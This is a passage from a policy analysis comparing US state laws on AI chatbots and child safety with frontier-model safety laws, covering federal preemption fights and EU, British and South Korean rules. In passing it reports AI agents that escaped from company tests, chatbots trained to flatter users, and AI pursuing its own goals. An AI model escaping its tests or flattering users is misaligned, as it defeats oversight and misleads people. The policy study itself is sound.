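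Advocacy groups work on both kinds of bill more often than sponsors do. The children's group Common Sense Media supported SB 53 and SB 1119. The Transparency Coalition, which focuses on protecting children, advised bill authors and gave expert testimony in more than 25 states in the first half of 2026. It lists the Illinois audit requirement among the year's highlights. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed SB 53, and a year later both opposed SB 1119 unless it was amended. Fights over chatbot bills therefore give industry lobbyists practice too.

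Companies can also join these alliances, with mixed results. Early in 2026 Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a ballot measure on children's use of chatbots. Other child-safety and policy groups objected to the measure and to how its backers had put it forward, and the backers halted the effort. Legislators then built SB 1119 partly on the measure's framework, and OpenAI publicly supported the bill on the day Newsom signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). A developer used to one set of audits may resist the next set less, or may expect to help write it.

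### Connecticut's combined law

Connecticut put rules on both kinds of harm into one statute, SB 5. The bill, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), left committee on April 2, 2026. On April 21 its main author, Senator James Maroney, replaced the text with an amendment that combined work from several committees, according to PPC Land (2026), and the Senate passed it 32 to 4. The House passed it 131 to 17 on May 1, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026). A broader bill passed the Senate the year before but failed when Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto.

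SB 5 covers companion chatbots, hiring software, children's social media feeds and the labelling of AI content. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* explains that the law's section on frontier models bars developers from punishing employees who report, with reasonable cause, a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. By January 1, 2027, large developers must also let employees report such dangers anonymously inside the company, keep them informed of what happens next, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

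On the view that laws on visible harms build capacity, a frontier provision became law because it was bundled with popular protections for children. Maroney could also draw on other states' work, since Connecticut adopted the same frontier thresholds as California and New York (Morrison Foerster, 2026). A legislature can evidently borrow frontier expertise from another state without first developing it by regulating chatbots.

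On the displacement view, the combined bill left room for only a few limited provisions on frontier models. Connecticut defined "catastrophic risk" and "large frontier developer" but did not require safety frameworks, transparency reports or incident reports to the state. The state will learn little about frontier models from these provisions because the regular reports stay inside the companies. It is unclear whether legislators traded away stronger duties or never seriously considered them. The vote totals do not settle this, since a member could have voted for the chatbot rules and ignored the rest. A separate vote on the frontier provisions would have been more informative.

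### What California's chatbot law taught legislators

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote a 26-page analysis, *SB 1119* (2026), before the committee heard the bill in July 2026. The analysis is good evidence that a law on a visible harm can require legislators to learn about model development. It explains how developers train neural networks on text, and why later adjusting the models using human ratings can make chatbots flatter their users.

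Staff also had to decide whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. They reviewed court opinions and scholarship and concluded that, until a court rules otherwise, a state may stop an AI system that is "operating on its own". California would face a similar question if legislators adopted the November recommendation to let officials shut down a dangerous frontier model.

The analysis also covers violent attacks, including a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but had not alerted Canadian police. If someone asked a model for help with a pathogen, legislators would face the same question about what a company should do after detecting a dangerous user.

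SB 1119, which legislators named Adam's Law after a California teenager who died by suicide, regulates the release of a product. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) describes its requirements. An operator whose chatbot is open to children must assess the risks to them before offering a new or substantially modified version in California, and must document reasonable measures to reduce those risks. The operator must also have an independent audit by January 1, 2029, or before the chatbot's first public release if that is later. It must repeat the audit every two years and before any substantial change that increases the risk to children.

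California's audit rules are therefore stricter for children's chatbots than for frontier models, whose developers need not hire an outside auditor. The chatbot rules also became stricter quickly. According to TechNet, legislators removed an audit requirement from early versions of SB 243 after industry objections. Newsom signed that law in October 2025 and vetoed the stricter AB 1064 hours later, as CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* recounts, but he promised to build on SB 243. Eleven months later he signed SB 1119, which requires audits. In this case a weak law led to a stronger one on the same subject, which is easier than leading to a law on a different subject.

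There is less support for the idea that visible-harm laws supply tested definitions. SB 1119 reuses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, but TechNet objected that companies were still preparing to comply with SB 243 and that the annual reports it requires would not begin until July 2027. Legislators had no enforcement record to show whether the definition worked.

The assessments will also reveal little about catastrophic risk. Operators must consider harm to children, including physical, financial and psychological harm, but need not ask whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. Many may be unable to find out. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, note that companies deploying AI rarely have the developer's information about how it built and tested a model.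 A small company that runs a companion app on another firm's model could pass its audit without learning what the model can do outside that app. The audits would be more useful for frontier regulation where one company both builds the model and runs the chatbot, as OpenAI does.

### Which tools carry over

Attorneys general have already asked for many of the tools a frontier safety law would need. In a letter about chatbots that flatter or delude their users, 42 of them urged AI companies to test models before release, let outsiders evaluate the models without fear of retaliation, and log incidents publicly. They also asked for a way to recall dangerous products and protections for employees who raise concerns. The letter is not binding, but the officials who signed it have now worked out what they would want from a developer.

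Liability rules written for visible harms can apply unchanged to larger risks. California's 2025 child-safety package bars companies from escaping liability by claiming that their AI acted autonomously, a defence that a developer might well try if its agent broke into a hospital's network. Tennessee went further in 2026, according to Engine, with a law on chatbots that simulate human conversation or emotional support. The law lets courts order companies to shut down or retrain a model that violates it. If judges uphold that power, other states could cite the precedent when they write shutdown rules for frontier models.

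| Tool | Use against visible harms | Value for catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | SB 1119 lets outsiders report harm to children to the operator and, by 2028, to the attorney general | High for procedures, if agencies share what they learn |
| Independent audits | SB 1119 requires them every two years | High for rules on independence and access, low for the tests themselves |
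| Assessment before release | SB 1119 requires one for new or substantially modified chatbots | Moderate, because the method carries over but the questions differ |
| Court-ordered shutdown | Tennessee's chatbot law, as Engine describes it | Potentially high, but courts have yet to test it |
| Criminal penalties for sharing images | SB 926 | Almost none |
| Parental controls and time limits | SB 1119 | None |

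Enforcing criminal penalties for sharing images does little to prepare officials to govern larger AI risks, because the defendant is usually a user who knows nothing about how the company trained its model. A prosecutor who has handled fifty such cases may be expert in digital evidence but still could not judge a developer's safety plan.

Incident reporting transfers better in principle, but California has divided it among three agencies. Frontier developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. Chatbot operators will send annual data to the Office of Suicide Prevention, and the public will send complaints about chatbots to the attorney general. Unless the agencies share staff or data, one may notice a pattern that the others never learn about.

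### Auditors and task forces

Several states are now creating a profession of AI auditors. Besides California's two laws and the Illinois audit mandate, Kalkar and colleagues list a Connecticut pilot under a separate 2026 act, HB 5222. The state may select up to five independent verification organisations to assess AI systems, and companies that pass can use the result in their defence in civil cases. Virginia has commissioned a study of the idea.

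The main limit on auditing is the supply of qualified evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that the pool is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies and their contractors. The two groups share social networks and views about which risks matter, so auditors may overlook what developers overlook. Child-safety audits could widen the pool by creating work for people with other backgrounds, such as child psychologists, and for firms that do not depend on frontier developers. A psychologist who can spot a manipulative chatbot cannot test whether a model would help a terrorist, but the rules for licensing auditors, protecting trade secrets and settling disputes would work for both kinds of audit.

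Kalkar and colleagues worry about the opposite displacement, arguing that designers of the new system are concentrating on frontier models and catastrophic risk, which could leave it poorly equipped to examine everyday harms. Their overview only partly supports this. Of the five state laws they list as enacted, only the Illinois law is limited to catastrophic risks, and they omit SB 1119, which requires audits for visible harms. But both federal proposals in the overview are limited to catastrophic risks, so the concern may prove better founded if Congress acts. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation, and some could gain work from the broader remit they recommend.

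State task forces have built less expertise on catastrophic risks than their number suggests. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found AI committees in 31 states and analysed all 18 that had published reports. They compared the reports with a database of risks drawn from 65 research documents. None of the reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against human interests, compared with 48% of the research documents. About three of the 18 mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57%. Half discussed AI systems that work less well for some groups of people, compared with 17%.

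The database makes the states look more negligent than they were, because Migineishvili and colleagues chose documents written specifically to classify AI risks. Most of the reports also date from 2023 to 2025, before agents broke out of company tests. It is harder to excuse the many vague recommendations and the several committees that mainly asked for more study or another committee. New Jersey also drew 19 of its 35 outside contributors from industry and only three from civic groups.

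California and Illinois published such reports and later passed frontier laws. Neither report discussed AI pursuing its own goals, so the ideas about loss of control in those laws must have come from elsewhere. New York passed a frontier law without publishing a report. Migineishvili and colleagues cite earlier research finding that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer-protection laws, but states already interested in regulating AI may be the ones that set up committees. A committee may also exist to promote the technology. Arizona's new House committee on AI and innovation advanced a measure that directs agencies to adopt AI and remove rules that stand in the way, according to Engine.

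### Telling displacement from building

Researchers could begin with California's committee analyses, which name the staff member who prepared them. They could count how many people who analysed frontier AI bills had earlier worked on deepfake or chatbot bills. That would show whether expertise passes from one subject to the other, though not whether the legislature achieved more as a result.

Comparing states could help show whether passing a companion-chatbot law leads to more or less legislation on frontier AI. By July 2026, 14 states had newly passed companion-chatbot laws or similar ones. California and New York already had such laws, four states held no regular session that year, and the other 30 met without passing one. For each of the 14 states that passed a law and the 30 that did not, researchers would record the frontier bills introduced, the hours of hearings on them and the duties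 in any that passed, from 2023 to 2030. They would then compare how these measures changed in the two groups, matching states by the party in control. Comparing changes over time would remove the effect of fixed differences between states, such as size.

If chatbot laws displace frontier laws, the 14 states should have done less on frontier models than the others in 2026 and should not catch up. If chatbot laws build capacity, any gap in 2026 should close, and the 14 should move ahead from 2027. The study could reliably detect only large effects. Comparing 14 states with 30 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, and a real effect could easily be half that size. Bills and hearings are better outcomes to measure than enacted laws, which will probably remain too rare to compare.

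Such a study would still need to separate the effect of capacity from that of a general interest in AI, which could also lead a state to pass chatbot laws first and frontier laws later. It could do this by comparing laws that should build different amounts of capacity. A chatbot law that requires audits or funds an enforcement team should build more than one that only requires telling users they are talking to a machine, and a new deepfake crime should build almost none. If frontier bills increased equally after all three kinds of law, interest in AI would be the better explanation.

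## How federal preemption treats child-safety and frontier laws differently

States can regulate AI only as far as federal law lets them. Since 2025, Republican leaders in Congress and the White House have tried several times to limit state AI laws, and most of their proposals made an exception for laws that protect children. Supporters of child-safety laws may defend the states' power to regulate AI in general, which would also protect frontier laws. But an exemption for child-safety laws may satisfy those supporters, leaving frontier laws with fewer defenders, and may steer legislators towards subjects that the federal government has promised to leave to the states.

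### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI, without setting federal rules for AI companies in their place. California and New York had not yet adopted their frontier laws, and the House bill would have kept both states from enforcing such laws until 2035. To fit the Senate's budget rules, senators changed the ban so that a state would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws only if it wanted a share of $500 million in new federal funds.

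At the end of June, Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, struck a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had long worked on children's online safety. The deal cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety, child sexual abuse material and people's rights over their name, voice and likeness. But a state law would lose this exemption if it placed an undue or disproportionate burden on AI systems, and companies would have argued in court that many child-safety laws did.

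Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day later, saying it would still let technology companies exploit children. She then sponsored an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

The lopsided vote exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to delete the provision once he had lost. Blackburn's change of mind may not have been decisive either. Democrats held 47 seats, so they needed only four Republicans to remove the moratorium, and Josh Hawley of Missouri, among others, had already come out against it. State officials had made opposition easier for Republicans. Forty attorneys general from both parties objected in May, and seventeen Republican governors objected in June, mainly to defend the states' right to make their own laws. Child-safety advocates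 probably determined when the moratorium fell and how completely, but state officials may have had enough influence to defeat it without them.

Even so, the vote is the best evidence that the politics of visible harms can protect frontier laws. Senators who talked mostly about children removed a measure that would have made frontier laws unenforceable. Distrust of the exemption was reason enough to do so, even for a senator who did not care about catastrophic risk. A firmer exemption might have won them over and left the rest of the moratorium in place.

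### The executive order and its exemptions

On December 11, 2025, President Trump tried again without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, which created the Justice Department task force on state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, the order also made any state whose AI laws counted as "onerous" ineligible for "non-deployment" funding from BEAD, the federal broadband programme. This funding is the money a state has left after building its networks.

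The order listed child safety and data centers among the subjects on which states should keep their laws. These exemptions limit what the administration would ask Congress to preempt but do not formally bind the task force. However, Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that the White House said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. The White House gave no such assurance about frontier laws, and Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) predicted in March that California's and New York's would be the most likely early targets.

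The federal government instead moved against Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, the only state law the order named. Broadband Breakfast reports that xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act before the legislature replaced it. The Associated Press gave a conflicting account in mid-June, reporting that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state AI law. On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission also sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law overrides acts like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

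Discrimination by software is a visible harm, yet it got no exemption. Federal preemption therefore separates child safety and a few other subjects popular with Republicans from everything else, rather than present harms from future ones.

### What states passed after the order

Brennen found that the state AI laws of early 2026 had shifted towards child safety, data centers and consumer protection. The order had promised to leave the first two alone, so legislators may have turned to them because they expected no federal challenge. But Brennen thinks both subjects would probably have drawn a lot of attention anyway, and that the exemptions may simply have made the order less of a deterrent to those laws.

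If the threat to broadband money had been working, states with more to lose should have passed fewer AI laws. The averages lean that way. By July, states that had enacted an AI law in 2026 had $742 million each in BEAD funding on average, against $921 million for states that had not. But one state can move these figures a long way. Adding California to the first group, as its September laws require, changes the averages to about $780 million and $874 million and cuts the gap nearly in half. (Brennen's article attaches these last two figures to the wrong groups, as the arithmetic shows.)

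Comparing states by party control also shows little. By July, about 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control. But these figures cover AI laws of every kind, and a White House that tolerates chatbot laws would probably not reduce the total. It would more likely reduce frontier laws in Republican states, where a Republican president has the most influence. No Republican-run state has passed a frontier law, but none had before the order either.

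Illinois passed a frontier law with nearly unanimous support, including from Republican legislators. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, telling the Associated Press that "we're pretty independent". The order evidently did not stop Illinois, a Democratic state, from passing the law it wanted. Whether it stopped a Republican state depends on what happened in Utah.

### Utah's combined bill

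In January 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, introduced HB 286, which combined child protection with frontier safety. Child-safety groups helped write it, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. Fiefia argued for the bill by telling the story of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide and for whom SB 1119 was later named.

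The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan for catastrophic risks, much like the one California requires. A developer would also have had to publish a child protection plan if it ran a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use. Both plans would have had to explain how the company used outside experts to assess the danger.

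The bill would have built the capacity to govern AI more directly than California's separate laws do. Companies would have reported incidents affecting children and incidents affecting the public at large to a single state AI office, whereas three agencies divide that work in California. Penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones would have gone into a single account. The legislature could have used that account to pay investigators and technical advisers on frontier models, so fines for harming children could have helped pay for experts on risks such as biological weapons.

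A Utah House committee backed HB 286 without dissent on January 27. On February 12 the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda but gives no reasons. The full House never voted on the bill, although some press accounts say it died in the Senate. The bill went back to the House Rules Committee on March 3 and expired with the session, according to the legislative history that Better Utah, an advocacy group, publishes.

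Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, told Axios that the memo had caused enough confusion to doom the bill. Sources disagree on whether the memo came before the House "circled" the bill, Utah's term for setting a bill aside. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) puts the memo days before the House majority leader moved to circle it, but the dated record in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the House circled it on February 5, a week before the memo.

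The memo therefore cannot have caused the initial delay, though private pressure might have. White House officials had spoken to Fiefia several times over the preceding weeks and urged him to drop the bill, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*. The memo better explains why the House never took the bill up again. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns and mentioned national security. It is reasonable to conclude that White House opposition helped kill the bill, but not that it was the only cause.

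Fiefia sponsored a second bill in the same session that covered only companion chatbots. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that Schultz promised the House would "for sure" move it forward. The House passed it by 68 votes to 1, eight days after the memo. Both bills had the same sponsor, chamber and concern for children, but only the one without frontier duties got a vote. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports that Governor Spencer Cox drew a similar line in defending the states, saying that developing a model to compete with China was one thing and selling sexualised chatbots to children in Utah was another.

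Better Utah records that the Senate then rejected the chatbot bill too, 12 to 15, on March 5. The bill covered an exempt subject but still failed, and the Senate's reasons are unclear. The session's deepfake bill did become law on March 24, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026).

Utah and Connecticut both put child-safety and frontier provisions in the same bill. In Connecticut, popular rules for children helped a few limited frontier provisions become law. Utah's frontier provisions were far stronger, and the child protection plan failed along with them. Bundling seems to help frontier provisions pass only when they are mild enough that no powerful opponent attacks the whole bill because of them, though two states are little evidence for a general rule.

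Defying the White House did not obviously hurt Fiefia. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He said at the December panel Keith covered that he would bring the legislation back. Fifty Republican state lawmakers had also written to Trump in March to protest the pressure on Utah and other states.

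### The federal bills of 2026

On March 20, the White House sent Congress an outline asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws it considered excessive, along with federal protections for children. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took a different approach in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released on June 4, and the FRONTIER Act, which followed on July 23. Both bills would displace some state laws but, unlike the moratorium, would impose federal duties on developers in exchange.

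| Measure | State laws it would displace | What it would leave to states | Duties on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | Little, until the failed deal on exemptions | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly; lawsuits and funding threats against "onerous" laws | Child safety and data centers, among others | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Some laws on AI development, for three years | Much of the existing body of state AI law | Published safety framework, transparency and incident reports, licensed outside verifiers |
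| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | General laws, rules for companies and people using AI, protections for minors, state purchasing | Incident reports and an outside assessment every six months |

The draft pleased few people. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote on June 16 to oppose the three-year freeze. They warned that the industry would use it in court against other kinds of state measures, much the same fear that brought down the Cruz–Blackburn deal. Fiefia, who signed the letter, later objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

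The FRONTIER Act would in some ways go beyond any existing state law. Illinois requires a yearly audit, but the bill would have federally licensed verifiers assess each large developer every six months, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. The Secretary of Commerce would also gain a power that no state official has. Crowell & Moring explain that the Secretary could suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

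In exchange, Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas that frontier laws mostly cover. If "new" means adopted after the federal act, the laws of California, New York and Illinois would stand. But California could not enact the mandatory audits that its experts recommended in November, and Fiefia's next bill would lose its central provisions. States could still tighten their chatbot rules for minors every year. Section 9(b) would therefore put into law the division between child-safety and frontier rules that the executive order only encouraged.

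After the midterm elections, Trahan proposed to change that clause into a floor, a federal minimum that states could exceed. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, the July bill would prevent a state from newly requiring 48 hours. Under a floor, a 48-hour rule would be allowed, but California's existing 15-day rule would be preempted. A court could easily tell which of two deadlines is stricter, but it would have more trouble deciding whether a yearly audit with full access to a model protects people better than a six-monthly audit with less access.

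By early December no federal frontier bill had become law. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Lau and colleagues note that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Besides the floor, the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when a company uses AI systems to build new ones with little human help. Other members have bills that go further, which would ban the release of superintelligent AI or require a working shutdown mechanism.

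Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and they are well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Keith's panel had speakers from a state legislature, an industry group and a privacy group, and none of the three confidently predicted a comprehensive law within a year.

### The case for a single national rule

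The argument for federal preemption is strongest for frontier models. A handful of companies build them, a catastrophe would cross state borders, and the federal government has intelligence and weapons expertise that no state can match. Even Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A federal law could also bind developers in every state, while a state law reaches only companies that do business there or choose to comply.

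Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that the cost of conflicting state rules falls most heavily on small firms and may drive some services out of a state. His example was online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. That conflict is real, but it arises from the child-safety laws that the federal proposals would mostly leave alone. There are fewer frontier laws, and they are more alike because the Illinois law builds on those of California and New York. Their main duties fall on companies with very large revenues.

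CCIA also estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so 94% of the saving depends on CCIA's own assumption about how much state laws slow adoption. If the true effect were half as large, the total would fall to about $320 billion. The estimate covers state AI laws in general and provides very little information about the three frontier laws.

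A national rule would be an improvement if it required at least as much as the strongest states do and Congress kept it up to date. Alan Butler of EPIC wants Congress to start by matching the strongest state protections. The weak point is timing, since Congress has not passed a frontier law, while states have passed three and revised one before it took effect. If a federal law froze state rules and then went years without being amended, nobody could respond quickly to a new danger.

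### Why the alliance of 2025 may not hold

On balance, the federal fight supports the view that political concern about visible harms protects the power to govern larger risks. The moratorium would have made every state frontier law unenforceable, and child-safety advocates helped defeat it. The evidence that exemptions steer states away from catastrophic risk consists of one stalled bill in Utah and a shift in subject matter that other causes could explain.

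In 2025, child-safety advocates had a reason to defend other state AI laws too, because they did not trust the exemption for their own. The savings clause for minors in Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act gives them less reason, since a child-safety group could see that its own laws were safe and spend its effort elsewhere. Some would still object, since groups such as Common Sense Media have also supported frontier laws, and the 203 state lawmakers opposed a freeze aimed mainly at AI development.

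Frontier laws now have other political support as well. Trahan's floor came more from a Democratic victory and a summer of AI incidents than from concern about chatbots. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and full control of six more states, and all three existing frontier laws come from states they ran. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier bills, has won a seat in Congress and plans to pursue federal safety requirements.

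If Congress took up preemption again with a bill that firmly protected state child-safety laws but displaced state frontier laws, opposition from child-safety groups and attorneys general would show that they support state power beyond the harms they work on. The 2025 vote cannot show this because their own laws were at risk.

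## The European Union, Britain and South Korea compared with the United States

The United States has fifty state legislatures, frequent elections and most of the companies that build frontier models. Any of these could explain why American laws on visible AI harms outnumber those on catastrophic risks, and democracies with other institutions might then show a different pattern. The European Union (EU), Britain and South Korea have all outlawed sexual deepfakes in some form, but they differ widely on catastrophic risk. The EU imposes binding duties backed by large fines. South Korea's duties applied to no existing model when they took effect. Britain has passed no law on frontier models, though a government institute tests most Western ones before release.

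### The EU's duties on the most capable models

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU and adds further duties for models "with systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, belongs in that category. According to Arab48's Arabic-language report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers of these models must try to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from cyberattack. Releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from these duties.

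These duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can examine a model itself, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

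The EU's category of systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk because it also includes serious damage to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite research finding that SB 53's category of catastrophic risk has no direct counterpart in EU law. The EU's systemic-risk duties are still its nearest equivalent to a frontier safety law.

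No AI disaster prompted the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not include them. National governments and the European Parliament added them during negotiations, after millions of people had used such a model through ChatGPT.

The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. On November 6 the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about agents that had escaped from company tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the AI Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had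 learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), probably because the Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market and the agents escaped during the companies' own tests. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

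### How a scandal changed a deregulation bill

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to lighten the burden of the AI Act (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). The proposal did not include a ban on sexual deepfakes. In late December, xAI gave its chatbot Grok an image-editing feature, and users of X began using it to undress real women and girls. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, estimated that Grok produced at least 6,700 sexual images on January 5 and 6 (The Next Web, 2026, *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*).

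The Commission called the images illegal and opened an investigation of X, but it acknowledged on March 11 that EU law did not ban AI systems capable of making them. The members of the European Parliament leading work on the omnibus had left such a ban out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. France and Spain pressed for one, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole package without it. The national governments added the ban to their joint position on March 10, and the main groups in Parliament agreed to it the next day.

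Parliament approved the final law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The law bans nudification tools and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and gives companies until December 2, 2026 to comply. It also postpones the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by sixteen months to December 2027, and the duties on high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028. In the recitals to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), legislators blamed late technical standards and slow national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

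The same law therefore strengthened protection against a harm whose victims are easy to see and delayed protection against discrimination, a present harm whose victims are hard to see. The omnibus did not change the timetable for the systemic-risk duties. Colorado's legislators had weakened their own discrimination law two months earlier.

Four governments threatened to block the package unless it included the ban, so this popular protection helped governments agree to postpone other protections. In Connecticut's combined law, by contrast, popular rules helped new duties pass. Parliament might have passed the delay without the ban, but members never voted on such a version.

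Unlike California's SB 926, which punishes individuals, the EU ban also binds the companies that offer AI systems. A company may not market a system designed to make such images, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly makes them because the company lacks reasonable safeguards. The safeguards suggested in the recitals include cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse requests, and filtering its output. Officials will therefore have to judge how easily users can get around a model's safeguards, as they would if the danger were a biological weapon. The AI Office enforces part of the ban alongside national authorities, so some of this experience should reach the officials who oversee frontier models.

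*EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of turnover. That is more than twice the maximum for neglecting systemic-risk duties. *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* (UA.News) reports that on the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed national regulators.

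### Whether the Commission resists vivid cases

With few exceptions, only the European Commission can propose EU laws. National governments nominate its members and the European Parliament approves them, so commissioners don't have to defend their votes to constituents. Unlike a state senator in California, a member of the European Parliament generally cannot respond to a scandal by introducing a bill. This should weaken the influence of vivid cases on EU law.

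The Commission's control over proposing EU laws seems to have caused delay at most in the Grok affair. The Commission had missed its August 2025 deadline for reviewing which AI practices to prohibit. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP who helped design the ban, said the Commission had lacked the tools to deal with the problem and perhaps the determination, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). But Parliament and the national governments can amend the Commission's proposals, so they could add the ban to the omnibus, which happened to be under negotiation. The ban became law about seven months after the scandal began. If Grok's new feature had appeared a year later, MEPs would have had to ask the Commission for another proposal and wait for it.

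MEPs had the usual electoral reasons to act. Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs leading the omnibus through Parliament, called the ban "something that our citizens expect", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Some also had a personal reason. Entrevue reports that a German think tank had found deepfake pornography associated with fifty MEPs.

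The Commission's distance from voters does not explain the systemic-risk duties either, since elected politicians added them, but it may matter more for enforcement. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen has suggested that companies' warnings about extinction could be marketing, though she said a company that thinks its system is very dangerous should not sell it. Her officials are still questioning the companies, because the law already gives them that power. Outsiders worry that political support will weaken. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil-society groups urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement.

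### Britain's expertise without a frontier law

Britain criminalised the sharing of sexual deepfakes in the Online Safety Act 2023, after the Law Commission, its official law-reform body, recommended changes to the law on intimate images. In 2025 the Data (Use and Access) Act also made it a crime to create such images of adults or ask someone else to make them. A dispute over AI and copyright dominated that bill's final stages. Parliament can add a short criminal clause to almost any bill, whereas duties on frontier developers would need much more text and probably a bill of their own.

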